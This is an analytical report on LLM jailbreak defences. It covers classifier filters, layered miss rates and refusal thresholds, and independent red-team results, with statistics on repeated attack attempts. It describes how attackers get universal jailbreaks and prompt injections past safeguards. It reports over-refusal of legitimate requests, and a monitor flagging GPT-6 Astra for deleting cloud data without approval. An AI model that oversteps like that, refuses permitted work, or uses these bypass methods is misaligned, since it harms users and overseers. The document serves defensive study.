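The best-documented filters of this kind are Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained them from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

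1. A model with no training to refuse writes requests that cover every category on the list, and then writes answers to them.
2. Programs vary these examples by translating them, rephrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model invents further attacks, and contractors supply harmless requests.
4. The developer trains one language model on the labelled examples to judge prompts and another to judge replies. The second model estimates after every token whether the whole reply will turn out to be harmful.

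If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new training examples. The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because they train the classifier to allow harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones.

Sharma and colleagues tested the finished classifiers on thousands of automatically generated jailbreak attempts aimed at information about chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86 percent to less than 5 percent. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The classifiers also added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

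People had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an earlier prototype. The 183 active participants could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that got all ten forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of their 113 reports achieved this. One seemed to, but only because a programming error in the surrounding system sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the reply.

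The prototype's record is less impressive than it sounds, because it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. The test also looked only for universal jailbreaks, which matter most when a novice needs reliable answers at many steps of a dangerous project. The prototype still failed on individual questions. More than 30 reports contained a sufficiently detailed answer to the easiest of the ten questions, and four contained one to the hardest.

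A public trial the following February went less well for the defence. According to Anthropic's announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a guarded model to answer eight forbidden questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that it left the classifiers unrepaired all week, and that an automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would find that hard to judge. Both points are fair, but the trial also limited participants to a week, and real attackers have longer.

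### A cheaper successor

The 2025 system classified prompts and replies separately, and further testing showed that attackers could exploit this. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply alongside the prompt and so can identify 14 as the answer to 6 + 8. To reduce computation, they first had a small classifier screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges, about 10 percent, to a larger one. They then replaced the small classifier with a probe, which sent on about 5.5 percent. For those exchanges, the final score combines the outputs of the probe and the larger classifier.

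Testers attacked each version. A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is a jailbreak that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt for comparison | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
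| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is the clearest gain. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system costs about 1 percent as much as running the model. It also reports an 87 percent drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. But the rebuilt version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

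The evidence on robustness is good but thinner. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break the final system over about 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak. If the final system were no better than the old one, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. This calculation assumes that the attempts were independent and the testers equally skilled. The models behind the filters also differed between the two systems, as did some of the questions and rewards. The final system is probably harder to break, but one vulnerability is too few to estimate by how much.

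Even when an attacker gets past a filter, the method he uses can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 with two attacks of a kind the older filters had trouble stopping. Its score on the GPQA science questions fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one attack and 32 percent with the other. An attacker may therefore get a wrong answer, which a novice would struggle to notice. The loss varies a good deal between attacks, however, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

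### Multiplying miss rates

Layers are attractive because their miss rates can multiply. If either of two filters can block an attack, the attack succeeds only when both miss it:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

Suppose two filters each miss 1 percent of attacks. If their errors are independent, the second misses 1 percent of what passes the first, so together they miss 0.01 percent, or one attack in 10,000. But if half of what passes the first also passes the second, together they miss 0.5 percent, or one in 200, and the second filter only halves the number of successful attacks.

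Even a weak correlation matters when miss rates are low. For two filters that each miss a share $m$ of attacks, and whose errors have correlation $\rho$, the joint miss rate is

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

With $m$ at 1 percent and $\rho$ at only 0.1, this comes to 0.11 percent, eleven times the figure for independent filters.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their prototype test against systems with successively more layers of safeguards. A model without any safeguards gave a forbidden answer to only about 16 percent of them, partly because testers had reworded the questions so heavily that even this model often gave no useful answer. Refusal training lowered the rate to about 14 percent, adding a prompt classifier lowered it to 2 percent, and adding an output classifier lowered it to 0.5 percent. The prompt classifier therefore let through about one in seven of the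 attacks that refusal training had missed, and the output classifier let through one in four of those that remained.

The failures are correlated because they share causes. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how far different safety techniques fail under the same conditions. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed together.

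Dung and Mai compare seven training techniques with seven possible failure modes, such as a model that behaves well only while it is in training. Training on human feedback, on AI feedback and on the judgments of a weaker model share almost all of these failure modes, because all three adjust the same kind of pretrained network in much the same way. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalised badly from its training. By contrast, debate and methods that edit a model's internal representations have mostly different weaknesses. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. They deliberately leave out monitoring, so their comparison does not directly cover filters.

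Filters trained on the same data can miss the same attacks. Suppose one attack in 200 uses a language missing from the training data of two filters, and both always miss it. Each filter also misses another 0.5 percent of attacks, independently of the other. Each then has a miss rate of 1 percent, and together they miss slightly more than 0.5 percent. A third filter trained on the same data would hardly help, because it would miss that language too. Filters can also share a weakness because they use the same base model or the same constitution with a gap in it.

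A patient attacker makes the overlap between the filters' failures worse, because he keeps only the prompt variations that get past every layer.

A developer can reduce the overlap by giving filters different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks. Using all of the model's layers, it missed about 1.4 percent of attacks, almost as few as a separate classifier that needed far more compute. The probe and this classifier agreed less in their scores than two separate classifiers did, and combining them worked better than combining the two classifiers. The probe was trained on much the same examples, labeled by another Anthropic classifier, so the benefit seems to come from using different evidence. But mistakes in those labels could still affect both.

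Miss rates do not multiply in every layered system. In the final Anthropic design, the large classifier receives only what the probe sends on, so an attack succeeds if either stage misses it. Two independent stages that each miss 1 percent of attacks would together miss 1.99 percent. The design makes sense because it saves so much computing, but the developer has to set the probe to send on anything remotely suspicious.

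### Where to set the threshold

A classifier scores each exchange, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests. How many more legitimate requests it blocks depends on how common attacks are, which Sharma and colleagues do not report.

If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a million requests contain 100 attacks and 999,900 legitimate requests. The table shows three possible thresholds. Its rates for blocking legitimate requests match figures that Anthropic has reported for different systems, but the shares of attacks stopped are invented for the example.

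| Threshold | Legitimate requests blocked | Attacks stopped | Legitimate requests blocked per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 (0.05%) | 90 | about 6 |
| Medium | 3,800 (0.38%) | 95 | 40 |
| Low | 440,000 (44%) | 99 | about 4,400 |

If every request comes from a different person, the high threshold turns away about six legitimate users for each attack it stops. At lower thresholds, each additional attack stopped means blocking far more legitimate requests. Going from the high threshold to the medium one stops five more attacks and blocks 3,300 more legitimate requests, or 660 for each extra attack. Going from medium to low blocks about 109,000 more legitimate requests for each extra attack stopped, and one attack still gets through.

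In general, if a share $b$ of requests are attacks, and the filter blocks a share $f$ of legitimate requests and a share $d$ of attacks, the number of legitimate requests blocked per attack stopped is

$$\frac{(1-b)\,f}{b\,d}$$

If attacks are a hundred times rarer, at one in a million, every figure in the last column of the table becomes about a hundred times larger. The high threshold would then turn away about 560 legitimate users per attack. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. A school would not accept it to protect its homework answers, but a developer might accept it to stop a serious attempt to make a chemical weapon.

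The same formula explains why developers treat accounts differently. If account review identifies a group of users for whom one request in a hundred is an attack, the medium threshold blocks only about two legitimate requests for every five attacks it stops. OpenAI does something like this with Astra, which refuses a broader range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher-risk. The drawback is that honest users whom the review has misjudged have more of their requests refused.

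Anthropic's two-stage design also improves the trade-off between catching attacks and refusing harmless requests. A false alarm from the probe uses some computing time but does not itself cause a refusal, so the probe can be set to flag exchanges very readily. Fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges it sent to the second stage would have ended in a refusal.

Over-refusal affects some users more than others, and an average over all traffic can hide this. A chemistry filter mostly blocks people by mistake when they ask about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intends. They might interrupt defensive security work, long-running agents, and even tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

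### What a fast repair changes

Automated methods have since beaten such classifiers. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced one that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers got past the company's early classifiers with prompt injections and that the company patched these vulnerabilities. The exchange classifier was a deeper repair because it changed what information the filter received.

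A repair shortens the life of a bypass. If attackers use one 20 times a day, closing it after two days instead of 30 cuts the number of uses from 600 to 40. It also makes attackers spend more of their time searching. Suppose an attacker needs $D$ days on average to find a new bypass, each one works for $L$ days, and he starts looking for the next only when the last has stopped working. He then has a working bypass for this share of the time:

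$$\frac{L}{L+D}$$

With $D$ at ten days, cutting $L$ from ten days to one lowers the share from 50 to about 9 percent. The share stays above zero as long as $L$ is positive, and it rises if automated attacks shorten $D$. An attacker who keeps several bypasses in reserve does better than the formula predicts.

A fix for a new jailbreak must not make old ones work again. OpenAI says it retests Astra against all the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and has a team on call day and night to respond to new ones. A fix can also cause more false alarms, as Anthropic's fix for Fable 5 did.

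Developers can't fix a bypass until they know about it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that reporting is now the weak point. They say that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report one, often under agreements that forbid researchers to discuss their findings. Barton-Cooper writes that he reported a universal jailbreak to Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

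Google, however, has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because such problems need long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has both experience and an interest in the matter. The two propose that an independent body publish how long each developer takes to fix a jailbreak. That would help settle the question, since outsiders could then see how large $L$ is.

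Even a quick repair comes too late to stop the first use of a bypass. An attacker who needs a single forbidden answer and has found a bypass nobody else has seen will have the answer before anyone can start on a fix. If he keeps the bypass to himself and uses it sparingly, the developer may never learn of it. Repair helps more when the harm takes many steps. An attacker who needs fifty answers over several weeks has to keep his bypass working all that time, and each request is another chance for him to be caught in account review.

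## What independent tests of deployed models have found

Most published failure rates for leading models come from their developers, who choose the attacks, what counts as a successful attack and which results to report. Outsiders have run fewer tests, and their methods differ so much that the same model can look secure in one test and weak in another. A result therefore means little unless the testers state which safeguards the system had, how much effort the attackers were allowed and what counted as a success.

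### Experts with hours to spend

The strongest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, whose experts attack leading systems in cooperation with the companies that build them. The Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. To meet its demanding standard, a jailbreak has to work across a range of forbidden requests and produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Getting past a filter can make a model's answers worse, as Cunningham and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4, but the Institute's results show that some jailbreaks avoid most of this loss.

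The Institute measures the difficulty of an attack by how long it takes an expert. The rise from ten minutes to more than seven hours that Davies described in his talk concerns biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The testers broke the first system with a publicly known attack, which they only had to find and apply. For the second, they had to develop a new attack, and the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. Two systems are weak evidence for that claim, especially since the Institute does not name them and they may come from different developers.

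Other systems and subjects had much weaker protection. Davies said his team needed about 30 minutes to break one company's latest model and about five hours to break another's. The UK AI Security Institute also found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. It attributes most of the variation to how much each company invested in its defences and which products it applied them to. Some subjects may also be easier to defend because they have few harmless uses, so a strict filter blocks fewer legitimate requests.

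In spring 2026, the Institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. The experts developed it in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The Institute did not verify OpenAI's final fix.

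OpenAI prepared more thoroughly for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes new classifiers that read the model's activations and more than 700,000 hours of chip time spent searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of the system card by the security vendor Penligent, the Institute's experts still found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The summary adds that the jailbreaks kept working through long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and seemed to leave the model's skill intact. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks the Institute reported.

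Breaking the safeguards of the best-defended systems seems to take a skilled team hours instead of minutes. The figures do not show a clear trend, because they cover different subjects and the attackers have improved along with the defences. The Institute's perfect record of finding universal jailbreaks may also have ended, since by Anthropic's own account the governments that tested Fable 5 had found none.

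Independent evidence on the newest models is thin. By late November 2026, the AI Security Institute had listed no post about jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Its September post on Astra was about how often the model attacked unauthorised targets in simulations. Results may still appear in the developers' own documents. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* cites external as well as internal jailbreak testing for its claim that Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

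### The same attacks on every model

Unlike the Institute's in-depth tests, FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks named models, running the same attacks on each one. FAR.AI built the attacks from 67 components, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The components can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500 from components that tend to work in practice.

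The researchers sent these attacks to the hosted models through the developers' own interfaces in June and July 2026. They used 72 forbidden requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Before the full test, they dropped attacks that did badly on a small sample. A response counted as a success if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one domain.

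| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is large. More than three quarters of the tester's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and nearly half were for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the tester had not tuned them to either model. Grok's weakest domain was cyber, where *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $24. The tester also found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models.

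Expert-guided testing found far more jailbreaks than random testing, but mostly in the same domains and models. Ranking the ten combinations of domain and weaker model by success rate gave almost the same order under both methods (a rank correlation of 0.93). An inexpensive random test can therefore show a developer where a model is weak, even if it badly underestimates how many attacks would work.

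A newer version was not always safer. The guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3, or worse, in the other four domains. This suggests targeted work on biology more than a general gain in robustness.

FAR.AI argues that any leading developer could close the gap, because the defences it recommends are publicly described and other companies already use them. The two strong results support this. But stronger defences also inconvenience users, which the dollar figures in the table do not measure. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It says they can also get in the way of harmless users, who may retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

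### How GPT-5.6 Sol could pass one test and fail another

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, while the Institute's experts found one in every round. Both results can be right because the attackers worked differently. FAR.AI fixed each attack in advance, including the wording of any follow-up message, so the model's replies could not affect what was sent next. The Institute's experts could study the system's responses and develop new attacks.

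Timm and colleagues left out attacks that search against the live model because running them for hundreds of requests on several models would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust systems. The Institute's own automated method relies on this kind of search.

The tests also covered different tasks and probably different versions of the model. FAR.AI tested only chat, while the Institute's jailbreaks worked on long agentic tasks. The Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch on 9 July, and OpenAI then mitigated the attacks the Institute had reported. FAR.AI tested the released model in the week of 13 July, so OpenAI may already have fixed some of the weaknesses the Institute found.

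FAR.AI's figure of $14,000 estimates the least that an attacker using its random search would probably have to spend, if that search can find a universal jailbreak at all. Someone with a better method might spend less. At an assumed rate of $500 an hour, the six hours that the Institute's experts needed for GPT-5.5 would cost $3,000. Few people have those experts' skills, so $3,000 isn't the market price of a jailbreak, but it shows that $14,000 isn't the minimum for every attacker. FAR.AI says that its result is "not a certificate of safety".

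### An automated attacker against three Claude models

Attacks that adapt to a model's replies can also run without an expert. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used an open model without safety training to attack Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A second round some months later added Fable 5.1. The attacker had 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from malware to insults and copyright infringement. An attempt counted as successful if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated the response harmful.

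This is a much lower bar than a universal jailbreak, since one harmful response to one request is enough. It also doesn't match the definition of a failure as something the developer's policy forbids, because the judges applied a general standard of harm. Anthropic may permit some of what they objected to, such as certain violent scenes in fiction.

All three models faced two types of attack. In the adaptive attack, the attacker read the model's replies and revised its prompts for up to three rounds. In the single-try attack, the attacker wrote one prompt and got no feedback. For each request, the whole adaptive search counts as one attempt.

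| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, adaptive attack | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success rate, single-try attack | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Success rate, both attacks combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success rate among replies, adaptive attack | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Success rate among replies, single-try attack | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

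Fable 5 had the lowest combined rate, partly because it often gave no reply. When it did reply, the adaptive attack succeeded almost as often as it did against Opus 4.8. An empty reply is a good outcome for a harmful request, but a model that often gives empty replies to harmless requests could also score well, because the test includes no such requests.

The newest of the three models, Fable 5.1, did worst. The single-try attack succeeded about 18 times as often against it as against Fable 5. Franco warns that the exact ratio is uncertain because the second round used a newer attacker model. But a stronger attacker alone is unlikely to explain the increase, because Fable 5.1 failed only about half as often as Fable 5 on child safety requests under the adaptive attack. The update seems to have improved some defences and weakened others, much as OpenAI found that jailbreak resistance had declined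 in GPT-6.2 Astra.

Success rates varied widely by subject. In cybersecurity, the combined success rate was 9.24 percent against Opus 4.8, 0.28 percent against Fable 5 and 1.17 percent against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was weakest on requests for psychological manipulation, where 45.6 percent of attempts succeeded. Fable 5 was weakest on misinformation, at 21.7 percent. Anthropic built Fable 5's heaviest safeguards around the most dangerous subjects, so it isn't surprising that failures were more common elsewhere.

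The study also supports FAR.AI's finding that fixed attacks rarely work on two of these models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. It used different attacks and different judges from FAR.AI's. In about 47,000 attempts on each model, ready-made attacks that never adapted succeeded 0.17 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04 percent against Fable 5.

Franco concludes that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". That claim is stronger than the results support. A person who wants one particular answer from Fable 5 and makes one attempt of each kind will usually fail, but someone who would accept any of several thousand harmful answers will get some quickly, because most of the successful adaptive attacks needed only one or two rounds. Franco did not model the filters and monitoring around a production system and expects them to reduce real-world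 success. On the other hand, the panel saw only responses that a first automatic scorer had flagged, so it could not catch failures the scorer missed.

### Models that did better under attack

A high failure rate under attack does not show how many of the failures the attack caused, because the model might have answered the same requests without it. The industry consortium MLCommons therefore sends each request twice, once unaltered and once as part of an attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) calls the increase in unsafe responses under attack the resilience gap.

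Researchers tested eight models with published weights, three small and five large, on 264 requests in eleven categories of harm. The results cover eleven known types of attack, each sent as a single message. A response was unsafe if it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable or gave practical help with it. On average, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08 percent without an attack to 18.65 percent with one.

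The three small models had an average gap of about 21 points. If the overall average weights every model equally, the five large models must have had an average gap of about zero. Three of the large models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one.

Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations for why these models appeared safer under attack, so the result does not show that attacks make them safer. A model may recognise the style of a known jailbreak and refuse without considering the request inside it. It may not understand the altered request, or the automatic judges may make different mistakes on responses to attacks than on responses to plain requests. The model may also be robust to these attacks but too willing to answer plain requests.

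A model that refused prompts because of their style would resist well-known attacks but not new ones, and it would also refuse harmless requests written in the same style. Claude v1.3 did this in the 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues. Testers could check for it by putting harmless requests into the same attacks. If a model refused those too, its low failure rate would be weak evidence that it can identify a harmful request.

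This benchmark is weaker evidence about deployed systems than the other tests because it covers no closed commercial models, no attacks over several exchanges and no agents. It also tests few models, and one of the three small ones had helped to generate prompts for one of the attacks, which may have inflated its gap. An earlier edition found a gap of 19.8 points, but it used different models, attacks and judges, so the drop to 7.57 is not evidence that models have become safer.

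### How the judge changes the score

Tests with thousands of responses need an automatic judge, and the choice of judge can determine the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight types of attack on three small open models and scored the responses with three judges. The simplest judge counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was a language model that checked whether the response refused and how specific and convincing it was.

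For one type of attack, the measured success rate across the same 150 cases was 96.0 percent (144 cases) with the refusal-phrase judge, 62.7 percent (94) with the classifier and 2.7 percent (4) with the language-model judge. The researchers read 50 of one model's responses and found that 31 only restated the request. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, so the refusal-phrase judge counted it as a successful jailbreak, although an attacker would have learned nothing from it.

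This type of attack ranked first of the eight under the simplest judge and last under the language-model judge. A developer who relied on the first ranking might spend months defending against an attack that hardly works. For another type of attack, the classifier found no successes, while the language-model judge found 56 in 150 cases. The classifier also reported the lowest average success rate of the three judges, 20.0 percent across all eight types.

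The language-model judge is probably the most accurate for the first type of attack, but Nguyen and colleagues had no human verdicts to measure its accuracy against. Their models were also small, and they used only 50 requests. The study is good evidence that judges can disagree widely, but it doesn't show how wrong each one is.

Better judges also give different results from one another. In Franco's study, the strictest of the five judges confirmed 20.0 percent of the responses the first scorer had flagged, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5 percent. The combined success rates therefore depend on how many judges must confirm a response.

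| Judges who must call a response harmful | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. The order of the other two depends on the rule, because Opus 4.8 looks worse than Fable 5.1 if one judge is enough and better if at least three must agree. The rates vary more than the order does, and Opus 4.8's highest rate is more than seven times its lowest.

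Some of this disagreement comes from responses that are hard to classify. About a fifth of the confirmed failures that Franco sampled from Fable 5.1 began by refusing or criticising the request and then supplied what it asked for. A judge who reads only the opening will call such a response safe. In the MLCommons project, nine human reviewers largely agreed on whether a response was unsafe (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement) but agreed much less on whether it legitimised the harm (0.54) or gave practical help with it (0.63).

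When testers have measured a judge's errors, they can estimate how those errors distort a result. Let $t$ be the true failure rate, $a$ the share of real failures that the judge misses and $b$ the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly counts as failures. The measured rate is then, on average,

$$m = t(1-a) + (1-t)\,b$$

FAR.AI compared its judges' verdicts with people's on 600 responses. The judges missed 23.6 percent of the real failures and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the other responses. If these rates held for every attack, one that worked on 90 percent of requests would score about 69 percent, below the 75 percent threshold for a universal jailbreak. It would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to reach that threshold. In biology, where the judges missed 33 percent of real failures, even an attack that always worked would score about 67 percent on average.

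The error rates vary between attacks, since ten biology jailbreaks passed the threshold for Grok 4.3. But FAR.AI's counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, and its finding of no biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 is somewhat uncertain. The counts of zero for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models look more reliable. When people checked 100 responses from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the judges' false-alarm rate was below 3 percent for both, and few attacks had succeeded against either model.

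At very low failure rates, false alarms become the larger problem. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 attempts, and a developer uses a judge with FAR.AI's overall error rates. The judge will flag about 230 acceptable responses and has roughly a three in four chance of catching the one failure. The measured failure rate will be about 2.3 percent, some 230 times too high. People can correct this by reading everything the judge flagged, but if the judge missed the failure, they would have to read the other 9,770 or so responses to find it.

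## What failure rates mean over many attempts, and how low a rate testing can prove

A failure rate usually describes a single attempt, but attackers can try again, and a popular service answers billions of requests. A rate that looks negligible can mean that a persistent attacker will almost certainly succeed and that the service will fail thousands of times a week. Very low rates are also hard to prove, because a test that finds no failures shows only that failures are too rare for a test of that size to detect reliably.

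### Repeated attempts

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt makes the model fail. The model then withstands that attempt with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to work, it withstands all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra failed on 0.21 percent of indirect prompt injections, or about one in 476. At that rate, an attacker has a 19 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, about 50 percent in 330 and about 88 percent in 1,000. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker needs about $0.69/p$ attempts for an even chance. If a developer cuts $p$ to a tenth, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts, which takes little extra effort if a program sends them.

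The formula also applies when nobody is attacking. In its simulation of internal coding work, OpenAI had a monitor grade Astra's behaviour on 54,218 tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of them (0.063 percent) for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. At this rate, a company that gives Astra 1,000 similar tasks has about a 47 percent chance of at least one such flag. With only 34 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 0.043 and 0.088 percent.

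The formula can also be run backwards. Gray Swan's outside test ran 1,810 prompt injections, taken from competitions the firm had held earlier in the year, against Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5 percent chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, averaged over the harmful behaviours tested, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If all attempts were independent and alike, Astra's failure rate per attempt would be

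$$p = 1-(1-0.085)^{1/15} \approx 0.6\%$$

The same calculation gives about 2.1 percent for Sol. Astra's 0.6 percent is nearly three times its rate in OpenAI's own test, but the two tests used different attacks and settings, so neither figure is Astra's failure rate in general.

Real attempts are not independent, and their chances of success vary. Some harmful actions are much easier to elicit than others, so 15 attempts at the same action tend to succeed or fail together. Attackers also learn from each response, which raises $p$ with further attempts, while a developer who blocks suspicious accounts lowers it. Gray Swan's attacks came from competitions held from January to April 2026, months before Astra's release. Attackers who could practise on Astra itself might do better.

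### When some requests are easier to break than others

Differences between requests matter a great deal when someone extrapolates from a few attempts to many. Suppose each request has its own failure probability $p$, which stays the same from one attempt to the next. A common way to describe how $p$ varies across requests is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$$

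If $a$ is well below 1, most requests are almost impossible to break and a few are easy. Averaging $(1-p)^n$ over this distribution gives the share of requests that withstand $n$ attempts:

$$\frac{\Gamma(a+b)\,\Gamma(b+n)}{\Gamma(b)\,\Gamma(a+b+n)} \;\approx\; \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\, n^{-a}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and the approximation holds for large $n$. For a single request, the model's chance of withstanding all $n$ attempts shrinks exponentially with $n$. The average over all requests shrinks only as a power of $n$, because the easy requests succeed early. Most requests that still haven't succeeded after $n$ attempts have $p$ below about $1/n$, and the share of all requests with $p$ that low is proportional to $n^{-a}$. Researchers saw such power laws in tests of 2024 models, and in 2025 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained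 them by a spread in the difficulty of individual requests.

The table shows four imaginary models that all match Astra's 8.5 percent at 15 attempts. Each entry is the average chance that a request breaks within the given number of attempts.

| How failure probability varies across requests | 1 attempt | 15 | 150 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.6% | 8.5% | 59% | 99.7% | about 100% |
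| Moderately ($a=1$, $b=161$) | 0.6% | 8.5% | 48% | 86% | 98% |
| Widely ($a=0.1$, $b=10.9$) | 0.9% | 8.5% | 24% | 37% | 50% |
| 8.5% always break, the rest never do | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

A test that stops at 15 attempts and reports only the final figure cannot distinguish these models, even though they would perform very differently against an attacker with 1,000 attempts. OpenAI's chart of the Gray Swan results helps by also covering 1 and 10 attempts, but a developer who wants to know what happens at 1,000 attempts should run some tests that long.

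The spread also determines how the developer should respond. In the third model, she can gain a lot by finding and fixing the weak requests. In the first model, no request is weaker than the others, so only a general improvement would help.

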